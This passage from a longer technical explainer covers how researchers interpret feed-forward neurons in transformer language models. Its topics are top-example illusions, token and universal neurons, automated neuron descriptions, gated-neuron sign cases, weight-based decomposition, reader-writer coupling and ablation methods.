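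To claim that a block stores facts in the everyday sense, one would have to show that it's possible to find, read and change one entry without disturbing the rest. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, describe a block that would pass this test. They set its weights by hand, with one neuron for every word in the vocabulary. Each neuron's reader is its word's embedding, and the embeddings are nearly perpendicular, so essentially only the current word's neuron responds. Each neuron's writer contains the log-probability of every possible next word. Editing the writer for "neural" would change what the block predicts after "neural" and almost nothing else.

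The model from the 2021 study can't have a separate neuron for each word, because its vocabulary has 267,744 words and its 16 layers together have only 65,536 neurons. Each input activates hundreds of neurons in each block, and their combined output usually favors a word that none of them favors individually. The neurons mostly respond to categories, such as time ranges or television shows, rather than to particular sentences from the training text. They are better described as overlapping pattern detectors that each adjust many word scores than as a memory, although a few in the upper layers come close to storing a phrase and its ending.

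Neither study tested whether a neuron holds a fact such as the capital of Canada. That claim came from Dai and colleagues in 2022, who introduced the term "knowledge neuron", and *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) describes it as an ambitious extension of the pattern findings. Lists of top examples and top words can't confirm it, because they don't show what the model would get wrong without the neuron. Even removing a whole block doesn't always look like a loss of stored information. In *More Than Memory*, Yang (2026) switched off one block at a time while models searched long texts for an answer. Switching off the last block improved the score for the correct answer in seven of eight combinations of model and task.

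## Text examples: what makes a neuron respond

The 2021 key-value memory study described each neuron from the 25 prefixes that activated it most, and researchers still usually study a neuron by reading its strongest examples. They should then test any pattern they find on new text, including near misses. If a neuron's strongest examples all mention forks, passages about spoons would show whether it responds to forks or to cutlery in general.

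A neuron's strongest examples can give a very misleading picture of what it usually does. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 at 1,000 tokens about chess and 2 at 100,000 tokens of legal text. The top 25 examples are all about chess. But at each token the neuron adds its down-projection vector multiplied by its activation, so legal text accounts for 200,000 of the 205,000 units of activation, or about 98% of the neuron's total output.

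### An illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the pattern in the top examples can depend on which texts the researcher uses. They studied coordinates of the vector that BERT's final layer produces for a whole sentence. They called these coordinates neurons, but the coordinates belong to the residual stream, not to the hidden layer of a feed-forward block.

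Of 164,246 questions from the website Quora, those with the highest values on coordinate 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. The top sentences from a collection of novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each list looked like good evidence for a simple description, but the three descriptions were unrelated.

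Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four text collections, each coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

The result for random directions matters most for feed-forward neurons, because the 2021 study didn't have its readers look at top examples for random directions as a control. Even a neuron with random input weights might have top examples that share a clear pattern, so finding a pattern doesn't show that training made the neuron detect it.

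Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes. Each text collection covers a different region of BERT's vector space, so its most extreme sentences differ. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest out in a direction tend to be similar, even if the direction has no connection to what they share. Finally, annotators differ in how readily they see patterns. One found 0.56 patterns per direction on average, and another found 1.6.

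The 1% of Quora questions that lay farthest from the others also filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed these questions.

### Looking at the whole range

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several text collections. They also tested for patterns across a coordinate's whole range. They sorted the sentences by their value on a coordinate, divided them into fifths, and counted how often a given word appeared in each fifth. If the five counts were in random order, they would rise or fall steadily in 2 out of 120 cases, or 1.7%. In any single collection, between 23% and 30% of coordinate-word pairs showed a steady trend, but only 1.9% did in all four.

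That 1.9% is still far above chance, since four independent random orderings would all be steady less than once in ten million cases. So some directions track a word consistently, but most trends that look convincing in one collection disappear in another.

The equivalent check for a feed-forward neuron is to read examples from the middle and bottom of its activation range as well as the top. EleutherAI, a research group, built this into an automatic test for features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features. The test takes examples from different tenths of the activation distribution and mixes in twenty random passages that don't activate the feature. A language model, given only a description of the feature, then has to identify which passages activate the feature. A description that fits only the strongest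 examples will score poorly.

### Token detectors, positional neurons and dead neurons

In models that use ReLU, an activation is either zero or positive, so researchers can count every time a neuron is on. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, did this for OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters.

Many neurons never turned on in more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In the largest model, over 70% of the neurons in some layers were "dead" in this sense, and all of these layers were in the first half of the network. Dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. The 350-million-parameter model had none, and it is the only one in the family that normalizes after each block instead of before it. This suggests that the number of dead neurons depends on details of the design.

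Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector only if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it turned on at least 95% of the time when any of them appeared. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, only about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million feed-forward neurons. One detector responded to "weather" in its various spellings, and another to "he", "him" and "himself". This is much better evidence than a list of top examples, because it covers nearly all of the neuron's activations and nearly all appearances of the tokens.

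Different layers detect largely different tokens. In the largest model, all the layers together had detectors for over 10,000 tokens, but no single layer had detectors for more than about 1,500. Most of these neurons also suppress the token they detect as a prediction for the next token. For example, the "weather" neuron promotes "patterns" and "conditions" as next words and suppresses "weather".

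Other neurons responded to a token's position in the text, whatever the text was about. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons turned on and off in regular bands of positions. Their bands were offset so that together the ten neurons covered every position. Larger models had no neurons with such regular bands, but some of their neurons were active only before or after a certain position.

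Voita and colleagues argue that positional neurons don't fit the key-value memory account. These neurons detect a token's position regardless of the text around it, and their down-projection vectors don't seem to promote any meaningful set of words.

OPT adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, which neurons can use to detect position. But when Voita and colleagues trained a small model without position vectors, it still developed positional neurons, though not the banded kind.

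### Neurons that recur across training runs

A neuron's pattern that arose by accident in training would be unlikely to reappear in a model trained from a different random starting point. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2-design models trained from different starting points. They ran 100 million tokens through each and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other four.

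With nearly 100,000 candidates, some neuron will always match fairly well by chance. So they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, which removes whatever is special about single neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is its highest correlation with any real neuron minus its highest correlation with any mixed one, averaged over the four models. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation exceeded 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family.

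Universal neurons tend to have large negative biases, so they are usually off and occasionally very active, as expected of a detector for a rare pattern. The pre-activations of the other neurons usually form a rough bell curve with no separate group of strong responses, which is evidence against treating most neurons as clean detectors. These neurons may still carry information, because two models could represent the same features in different mixtures of neurons.

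To find out what the universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as whether a token contains a digit. Each test divides the tokens into two groups, and its score is the share of the variance in the neuron's activation that the division explains:

score = 1 − [(1 − β) · variance without the property + β · variance with it] / total variance

where β is the fraction of tokens with the property. Suppose 1% of tokens have it, and the neuron's activation averages 3 on those tokens and 0 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. The score is then 0.90. If the neuron responds just as strongly to another, unrelated 1% of tokens, the score drops to 0.47. The formula thus penalizes a description that covers only one of a neuron's patterns, which a list of top examples might not reveal.

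The most common type of neuron responded to a single word or part of a word, and most of these neurons were in the first two layers. Eighteen of the 26 letters of the alphabet had a universal neuron that responded most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. Other neurons responded to the previous token, grammatical properties such as negation, or topics such as places in Canada.

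Many of these neurons had near duplicates, including 105 that responded to the marker at the start of a text. Few had identical weights. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that near duplicates may respond to the same common pattern but to different rarer ones, or that averaging several noisy detectors gives a more reliable result.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five small GPT-2 models through training. Using a similar definition, they found that 4.74% of neurons were universal after 100,000 steps and 5.71% after 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

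### Descriptions written by language models

Reading examples by hand is too slow for models with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead for all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2. They gave GPT-4 the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly, with the activation at each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of the neuron.

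GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation at each token of other excerpts, using only the description. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real values, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Most descriptions scored poorly, and the average was 0.151. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons were not very interesting. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, so the low average is partly due to GPT-4's limitations and not just to the neurons.

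A description can score highly and still be wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) explain that the score came from ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000" but not "2001", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If only one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts will reveal the mistake.

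Huang and colleagues audited 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they generated sentences containing words that fit the description and collected other sentences in which the neuron was active. The neurons were active on 64% of the words that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the cases in which the neurons were active. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was not active on one instance of "Thursday" but was active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

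The audit counted any activation above zero as a response, which is a strict standard for a GELU model because many tiny positive activations have little effect. A description that covers only the strong responses could still be useful. Words that fit the description but produced no positive activation are a more serious problem.

Huang and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to recognize each described concept from several neurons. The classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.73 using the 16 neurons whose descriptions were closest to the concept, and 0.69 using 16 random neurons from the same layer. Information about the concept was therefore spread widely across the layer, and the neurons that seemed specialized for it were only slightly more useful than random ones.

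Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, improved the method and applied it to all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with gated blocks. A language model wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron's most positive activations and another 25 for its most negative ones. A second model, trained to predict activations, chose the best. Generating several candidates matters a lot, since five attempts for one neuron scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The highest-scoring description was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB".

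On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert tried about three descriptions per neuron. When a different model made the predictions, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, so the absolute scores depend heavily on the predicting model. These scores can't be compared directly with the 0.151 from GPT-2, because the models, texts and scoring methods differ.

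The excerpts used for scoring were the 20 strongest and only five random ones, so the scores don't measure how well the descriptions fit moderate activations. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and mention neurons with "bible" descriptions that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. *NeuronScope* (2026) points out that automatic methods also produce vague generalizations when they ask for a single description of a polysemantic neuron.

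### Neurons that respond to the surrounding text

Some neurons respond to the kind of text around the current word and depend little on the word itself. Their top examples are hard to interpret because the token with the highest activation may be an uninformative word like "the". In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) found hundreds of such neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small by calculating what each surrounding word contributes to them.

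The calculation relies on six attention heads that spread their attention over much of the preceding text. In these heads, the sum that softmax divides by is fairly stable from text to text, so Gibson measured it once on a single "calibration text" and treated it as a constant. What the heads contribute to a neuron's pre-activation is then approximately a weighted tally:

contribution = p₁c(t₁) + p₂c(t₂) + … + pₙc(tₙ)

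Here c(t) is a fixed number for each token t, calculated from the model's weights, and p depends on the token's position. Sorting the vocabulary by c(t) shows which tokens raise or lower the neuron's value.

For neuron 704, the top words include "British", "London", "colour", "favour" and "centre", and the bottom words include "color", "favor", "center", "mom" and "Texas". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English across many words. The top list also contains fragments such as "recogn", presumably because GPT-2 splits "recognise" after those letters.

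This method doesn't depend on finding the right examples, and it can reveal neurons that weren't active on the calibration text. Its main weakness is that the sum is less stable for some texts than for others. Computer code, which has few common words like "the" and "of", gave unusual values in some heads. Gibson also did the analysis with "the" as the current token and only in the first layer, where the heads read token and position vectors directly.

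These neurons fit the detector picture, but what they detect is an accumulation of weak evidence, which the attention heads add up.

### Gated neurons have four cases

A gated neuron's activation is positive when its two readings are both positive or both negative, and these two cases may occur in completely different texts. Choi and colleagues separated positive from negative activations, but did not separate the two sign combinations that produce each.

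Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built GLUScope, a tool that shows the strongest examples for each of the four combinations. They ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-7B-0424, a model with public training data, and recorded how often each combination occurred for every neuron. Neuron 31.9634, in the final layer, shows why distinguishing the combinations matters.

| Gate reading | Plain reading | Activation | Share of tokens | Strongest examples |
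|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Negative | 67.7% | The next word is usually an adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| Negative | Negative | Positive | 17.34% | "Again" is the next word or a plausible one |
| Positive | Positive | Positive | Part of the remaining 15% | No obvious pattern |
| Negative | Positive | Negative | Part of the remaining 15% | No obvious pattern |

The neuron's writer is close to the output embedding of "again", so a positive activation makes that word more likely. Both of the neuron's readers point in roughly the opposite direction. When the stream already points toward "again", for instance after "once", both readings can be negative. This makes the activation positive, and the neuron adds more of the "again" direction.

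The gate reading was positive and the plain reading negative at more than two thirds of tokens, although Gerstner and Schütze had expected the signs to match most of the time because the two readers are so similar. When the signs differ in this way, the activation is negative and lowers the score of "again". This might help when a different adverb should come next, but Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious connection between those examples and "again".

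An ordinary list of top examples would miss the clearest pattern, which appears when both readings are negative. The largest positive activation, 3.48, came from two positive readings, at the word "door" before "often". The largest from two negative readings was only 1.58, because SiLU never falls below about −0.28. Even that required a plain reading of about −5.7 or lower. Listing positive and negative activations separately wouldn't help, because examples from two positive readings would still fill the positive list.

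This example shows that a gated neuron can look meaningless in a standard survey and still have a clear role in one of its four cases. It doesn't show how common such behavior is, because Gerstner and Schütze chose this neuron for its interesting-looking weights. Since most current models have gated blocks, surveys of OPT and GPT-2 can't establish how many neurons in current models are interpretable.

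### What correlation with text can't show

A description of when a neuron is active doesn't explain what its activity does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to periods. Its activity might lead later layers to capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences. The top examples and the score would be the same in either case. The description could also fail on text unlike the sample, because a neuron that responds to one property will seem to respond to any other property that always occurs with it in the sample.

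A strong correlation also doesn't show that the model uses the neuron for the property in its description. Huang and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the value it has for another year should change the answer accordingly. They found little or no such effect, even for neurons with the highest-scoring descriptions. This may be because many other neurons carry the same information, as the classifiers trained on random neurons suggest, so changing one is not enough.

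## Reading a neuron from its weights

A neuron's weights, unlike its strongest examples, don't depend on which texts a researcher chooses. Vocabulary projection shows which tokens the neuron's input weights match and which tokens its output weights promote. The angle between the input and output weight vectors shows whether the neuron strengthens or weakens what it responds to.

The angle is usually measured by its cosine, the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. In the three-neuron block from the first section, the cosines are 0.32, 0.89 and −0.32, so neuron 2 writes in almost the same direction it reads, while neuron 3 writes partly against the direction it reads. Such values could easily arise by chance in two dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions the cosine of two random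 directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so a value of 0.3 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

### Separating the concepts in one weight vector

In 2022, annotators read the top tokens of GPT-2's writer vectors and found that most of the tokens fitted no concept. One possible reason is that a single writer vector mixes several concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduced ROTATE, which tries to separate these concepts without running any text through the model.

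ROTATE looks for directions that give a few tokens extreme scores and leave the rest almost alone. Kurtosis measures this:

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

Here z is a token's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. If 10,000 scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, except that ten related words score 10, the kurtosis is about 7.7. If a vector of the same length divides its weight equally between those ten words and an unrelated group of ten, each of the 20 words scores about 7.1 and the kurtosis falls to 3.6. Mixing concepts lowers kurtosis, so a search for high kurtosis might find vectors that separate them.

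Avrahamy and colleagues checked this on neurons in which earlier researchers had found clear concepts. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. The check is partly circular, because the earlier researchers picked out these neurons partly by their readable vocabulary projections.

To search for a direction, ROTATE reflects the weight vector w in a mirror that it can tilt:

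v = w − 2 · (w·h)/(h·h) · h

The vector h is perpendicular to the mirror. If w is (3, 4) and h is (−2, 4), then w·h is 10 and h·h is 20, and reflecting w gives v = (5, 0), which has the same length as w. With the right h, a reflection can turn w into any vector of that length, so one reflection is enough. A true rotation, which the method's name suggests, takes two reflections, but using two gave practically the same results as using one.

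Gradient descent adjusts h to minimize

loss = −λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v's projection) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the rest penalizes v for pointing away from w. Without that penalty, the search could settle on any readable direction, even one unrelated to the neuron. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

The resulting v is a "vocabulary channel". Before looking for the next one, ROTATE masks the tokens with the most extreme scores, so they no longer count toward the kurtosis, and starts again from a new random h. In a test of 20 rounds without masking, the search repeatedly found the same direction, and the channels together accounted for only 19% of the weight vector's length, compared with 78% with masking. ROTATE also masks "glitch tokens" from the start, because these under-trained tokens have extreme embeddings that would otherwise pull the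 search toward them. The main experiments used 50 rounds per weight vector.

Runs from four random starting points found much the same channels, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.9 between matching ones. The channels' top tokens had a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000 in the original vector's projection. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that channels reveal tokens that the ordinary projection does not. But random tokens would also have a median rank near the middle, so showing that the neuron uses the channels requires tests of its behavior.

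### Whether the channels match the neuron's behavior

The tests covered 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. Both are gated models, and the tests of what activates a neuron used its gate vector. For each channel, a language model wrote a description, then 40 sentences that fit it and 40 that didn't. A channel counted as faithful if the neuron's peak activations were significantly higher on the sentences that fit.

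The completeness test started from texts that strongly activate the neuron. For each text, Avrahamy and colleagues found the channel that best matched the model's internal vector. A judge model then had to pick that channel's description from a list that also included four descriptions from other neurons.

| Test | Method | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
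| Faithfulness | ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness | Better autoencoder baseline | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness | Random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness | ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness | Better autoencoder baseline | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Completeness | Random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The baselines used the sparse-autoencoder features closest in direction to the neuron's gate vector. Faithfulness ranged from 0.33 to 0.49 across the two versions of this baseline, compared with 0.46 to 0.71 for ROTATE. ROTATE's lead is consistent, but in three of the four layers about half of its channels failed the test. Its descriptions also depended on data, because the model that wrote them was given example texts as well as each channel's top tokens. One of the two baselines used the same kinds of information, so the comparison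 with it is fair.

Neurons in early layers are harder to read this way because their outputs are used by later layers and needn't line up with any token's output embedding. In Llama, faithfulness was about 0.50 in layers 4 and 8, compared with 0.71 in layer 18. Gemma uses the same vectors for its input and output embeddings, which makes the projection more meaningful near the input, and its faithfulness hardly changed with depth (0.47 in layer 2 and 0.43 in layer 24). At any depth, the method can't describe neurons that respond to position or that adjust the model's confidence without favoring particular words.

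Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from a neuron's gate vector. For example, removing the channel (1, 0) from the gate vector (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The input (2, 0) then gives a reading of 0 instead of 6, while the input (0, 2) still gives 8. In the real neurons, removing a channel brought the activation close to zero on the texts assigned to that channel and left it almost unchanged on the others. Some drop on the assigned texts was inevitable, because each text was assigned to the channel it matched best. The small effect on the other texts is better evidence that the channels are separate.

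For writers, they put the writer's weight vector into the model in place of a token and prompted the model to repeat it. Removing a channel from the vector made that channel's top tokens 87% to 90% less frequent in the model's answers. Removing a different channel from the same writer made those tokens 14% to 24% more frequent on average, with wide variation. This test is more convincing than a list of top tokens because the vector passes through the whole model, but in normal use the model never receives a writer's weight vector by itself as input.

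Combining the channel descriptions also produced good descriptions of whole neurons. For 150 Llama neurons, a judge model compared them with descriptions that Choi and colleagues had made from each neuron's strongest examples. On texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, ROTATE's descriptions won 63% to 69% of the comparisons. Against descriptions made from both top examples and ordinary vocabulary projections, they did little better than tie on the 100 strongest texts but won more clearly on the next 400. This fits the earlier finding that descriptions based on top examples match weaker responses poorly, although even the 500th-strongest text is near the top of a neuron's range.

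A single list of tokens can leave out much of what a neuron does. For example, neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma has an activation of 2.76 on code with minus signs and comparisons, and −4.53 on "it wasn't until 1817 that the city". Its gate vector has separate channels for "negative" and "until". A positive activation promotes words such as "negative" and "positive", while a negative activation reverses the neuron's output vector and promotes "wasn't", "until" and "wait". In both cases the neuron promotes words related to what it detected.

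### Enrichment and depletion

Many neurons in gated models behave this way. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze calculated the cosines between each neuron's weight vectors in 12 such models.

A gated neuron with gate vector g, plain reader r and writer w adds SiLU(x·g) · (x·r) · w to the stream. Suppose x·g is positive and w points the same way as r. The neuron then adds a vector along r when x·r is positive and along −r when x·r is negative, so it strengthens the existing component along r in both cases. If w points the opposite way, the neuron weakens that component.

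The classification also depends on whether the gate vector lies along the writer's direction, measured by the absolute value of the cosine between them. The sign doesn't matter because reversing both r and w flips it without changing what the neuron does. The cutoff for both cosines is 0.5.

| Cosine of plain reader and writer | Gate vector along the writer's direction | Gate vector not along it |
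|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| In between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons fell outside the orthogonal-output class, rising to as many as half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between a neuron's plain reader and its writer was positive in early layers and negative at the end. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early neurons add related information to a concept, such as "Dublin" when the stream contains "Ireland", and that the late ones remove information that isn't needed to predict the next word. They hadn't yet tested either idea by removing neurons.

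In OLMo-7B, the enrichment neuron 28.4737 promotes "review" when the stream already points toward "review", for instance after the description of an e-book. Both readers of the conditional depletion neuron 29.10900 point away from "these" and toward words like "today" and "nowadays". When such words are likely, the neuron promotes "these", which makes sense because "these days" could come next. It counts as a depletion neuron because it reduces the "not *these*" direction that it reads, but this raises the score for "these", so depletion doesn't necessarily mean suppressing a word. Gerstner and Schütze picked these examples from the last few layers for their readable weights, so less readable neurons may behave differently.

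In most neurons, the gate vector and plain reader are close to perpendicular, but they can still respond to the same concept. If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a concept in the direction (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with both. The neuron then has an open gate and a positive activation for only a quarter of all directions in the plane, compared with half if the two vectors were identical. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and suggest that it makes detection more precise.

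*Weakening neurons* (Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze, 2026) continued this work. According to Oh and colleagues, it divides gated neurons into strengthening and weakening ones by comparing their cosines with those of mismatched readers and writers. The subtitle includes the phrase "outsize influence" about weakening neurons.

### The re-pairing test

A cosine describes a single neuron. To test whether training matches writers to their readers across a block, Oh and colleagues kept all the readers and writers in a trained block, shuffled which writer went with which reader, and compared the real block with 999 shuffled versions.

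The comparison uses a matrix J, which gives the change in the block's output for any small change in the stream. Each neuron's contribution to J is the product of its writer and its "effective reader", which is the reader multiplied by the activation function's slope at that input and adjusted for normalization. The test measures how symmetric J is:

C = (sum of each entry of J times its mirror image across the diagonal) / (sum of the squared entries of J)

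For a single neuron, C is the squared cosine between its effective reader and its writer. Suppose a block has three neurons in three dimensions, each with an effective reader along its own axis and a writer pointing in the opposite direction. Then C is 1. If we give each neuron the next one's writer, C falls to 0, although the block still has the same readers and writers.

Oh and colleagues trained ungated GELU models with 29, 124 and 405 million parameters, at least three times each. Every trained model scored higher than all its shuffled versions, while untrained models scored about the same as their shuffled versions. Shuffling readers and writers together left the score unchanged, as expected, because it only relabels the neurons.

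The test gives strong evidence that training matches writers to readers, but the match need not reflect meaning. Small language models trained on shuffled tokens and a small autoencoder trained on images of handwritten digits also passed. In the middle layers of the 405-million-parameter models, about a third of the symmetry came from matches between a neuron's own reader and writer. The rest came from pairs of neurons that each read what the other writes, which examining neurons one at a time would not reveal.

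### Writers that oppose their readers

C is the same whether a writer points along its reader or against it, because squaring the cosine removes the sign. To recover the sign, Oh and colleagues averaged each neuron's effective reader over several inputs and took its dot product with the writer. In the 405-million-parameter models, the dot product was negative for 83.2% of neurons, compared with half before training. That figure used only eight text positions. With 4,096 positions, which give a more reliable sign for weakly coupled neurons, it rose to about 95%.

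A negative result means that the neuron counteracts changes in the direction it reads. Suppose the reader has length 1, the writer is −0.2 times the reader, and GELU's slope is about 1. Ignoring normalization, if something pushes the stream by 1 along the reader, the neuron adds about −0.2 in the same direction, leaving about 0.8 of the push.

To see how writers come to match their readers, Oh and colleagues shuffled the writers of the smallest models partway through training, then continued training. Each writer turned toward the one its new reader would have had without the shuffle, while the readers hardly moved. When they shuffled the readers instead, most of the change was again in the writers. This happens because each training example changes a writer in proportion to the neuron's activation, so the reader determines which examples affect the writer.

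The regrowth was incomplete, and the down-projection vectors ended with cosines of only 0.2 to 0.6 with those in the undisturbed run. After the three earliest shuffles, the models still finished within 0.004 nats of the undisturbed run's loss, so the original pairing wasn't the only one that worked.

The opposition depends on word order. Strongly opposed neurons didn't form in small models trained on randomly ordered tokens. When Oh and colleagues kept the order within chunks of four tokens and shuffled the chunks, the coupling of each block's 16 strongest neurons reached more than half its normal strength. With chunks of 32 tokens, it reached full strength. This suggests that the opposition comes from relationships between nearby words, but they leave open why training produces it and how it helps later blocks.

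### How gates change the sign

These results seem to conflict with the many enrichment neurons in the early layers of gated models. This is partly because a gate can reverse the effect expected from the weights. For example, SiLU turns a gate reading of −1 into −0.27. If the neuron's writer equals its plain reader and the plain reading is 2, the neuron adds −0.54 times the reader, which weakens what it read. With a positive gate reading, the same neuron would strengthen it.

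In the first layer of OLMo-1B, a gated model, the plain reader and writer point in opposing directions in only one neuron in 200. When Oh and colleagues used effective readers, which include the gate's values on real text, the reader and writer were opposed in all but one neuron in 200. Many gates in the early layers had ended up negative during training. When they excluded contributions from positions where the gate was negative, the weights and the effective readers gave the same sign for 90% to 92% of neurons in each gated model they tested.

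Gerstner and Schütze found a related tendency in OLMo-7B, where the gate's pre-activation is less often positive in neurons whose output weights align more closely with their ungated input weights. An "enrichment" neuron can therefore strengthen a pattern when its gate is strongly positive but weaken it slightly on most other text. Someone reading only the weights would predict the strengthening but miss the weakening.

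Ungated models have a milder version of this problem, because GELU's slope is negative for inputs below about −0.75. In the 124- and 405-million-parameter GELU models, the weights alone still gave the right sign for 96% to 99% of neurons.

### Output for later readers

Oh and colleagues also examined what every neuron in the three 405-million-parameter models does when active. Only one in 12 directly changed the next-token scores by more than a quarter of the gap between the top two tokens, and five in six of these were in the last quarter of the layers. Seven in ten neurons fell below that threshold and wrote in a direction opposed to their own readers, but readers in later blocks responded to what they wrote.

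Most neurons mainly change the input to later neurons, so "pattern in, next word out" is the wrong description of them. The top tokens of such a neuron's writer may be accurate as a projection and still miss this effect. A better description would include the later readers that the writer matches. The effect fades with distance, with about three fifths of a contribution remaining after four blocks and about a fifth after twelve.

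The threshold of a quarter is arbitrary. Because hundreds of neurons are active at once, small direct effects can add up, so the one-in-12 figure doesn't measure how much direct effects contribute to the prediction. The figure also comes from fairly small, ungated models, and nobody has yet published the same count for a large gated one.

A neuron that writes against its reader can still raise the score of the correct next token. In OLMo-1B, 243 of the 256 most strongly coupled neurons wrote against their readers, and 177 of those 243 raised the correct token's score on average. In one of the 405-million-parameter models, 167 of 381 did.

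## Interventions: changing neurons and watching the output

To find out whether a model uses one or more neurons, researchers run it on a prompt, overwrite those neurons' activations partway through, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the output with the original. Any difference is an effect of the overwriting, and researchers can't establish such effects from top examples or weights. The effect is still easy to misread because it depends on the new activation values.

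### Ablation, swapping and forcing

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to 0, so the neuron adds nothing to the stream. But 0 is not a neutral value for many neurons. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes a neuron in GPT-2 Small's last block that is active on 91% of tokens, with an average activation of 0.79. If its activation on some prompt is 1, zero ablation removes all of it, including the 0.79 that is typical across texts. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over a set of texts, here 0.79, so it removes only the 0.21 that is specific to this prompt.

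In activation patching, researchers replace the neuron's activation with its activation from another prompt. If the prompts are "The parent" and "The parents", the swap changes only the information the neuron carries about that difference. In forcing, or steering, researchers set the activation to a chosen value or multiply it by a chosen number, as in the 2022 experiment that made GPT-2 less toxic.

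Ablating a neuron tests whether the model's output on a given prompt depends on it, while forcing its activation to a chosen value tests what effect the neuron can have on the output. If two neurons carry the same information, ablating only one may change nothing, even though forcing either could change the output. A forced activation can also be far larger than any the neuron reaches on real text.

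### Estimating effects from gradients

Ablating every neuron separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs per prompt. Using gradients takes far less computation, because one backward pass gives the slope of the output with respect to every activation. Multiplying a neuron's slope by its activation estimates the effect of zeroing that neuron on the output.

The estimate can be badly wrong when the output isn't linear in the activation. Suppose the output rises one-for-one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 3 the slope is 0, so the estimate is 0, but zeroing the neuron would lower the output by 1. Integrated gradients averages the slope over the whole path from 0 to 3, which gives 1/3. Multiplying that by the activation of 3 gives the correct answer, 1. But each step along the path needs its own backward pass.

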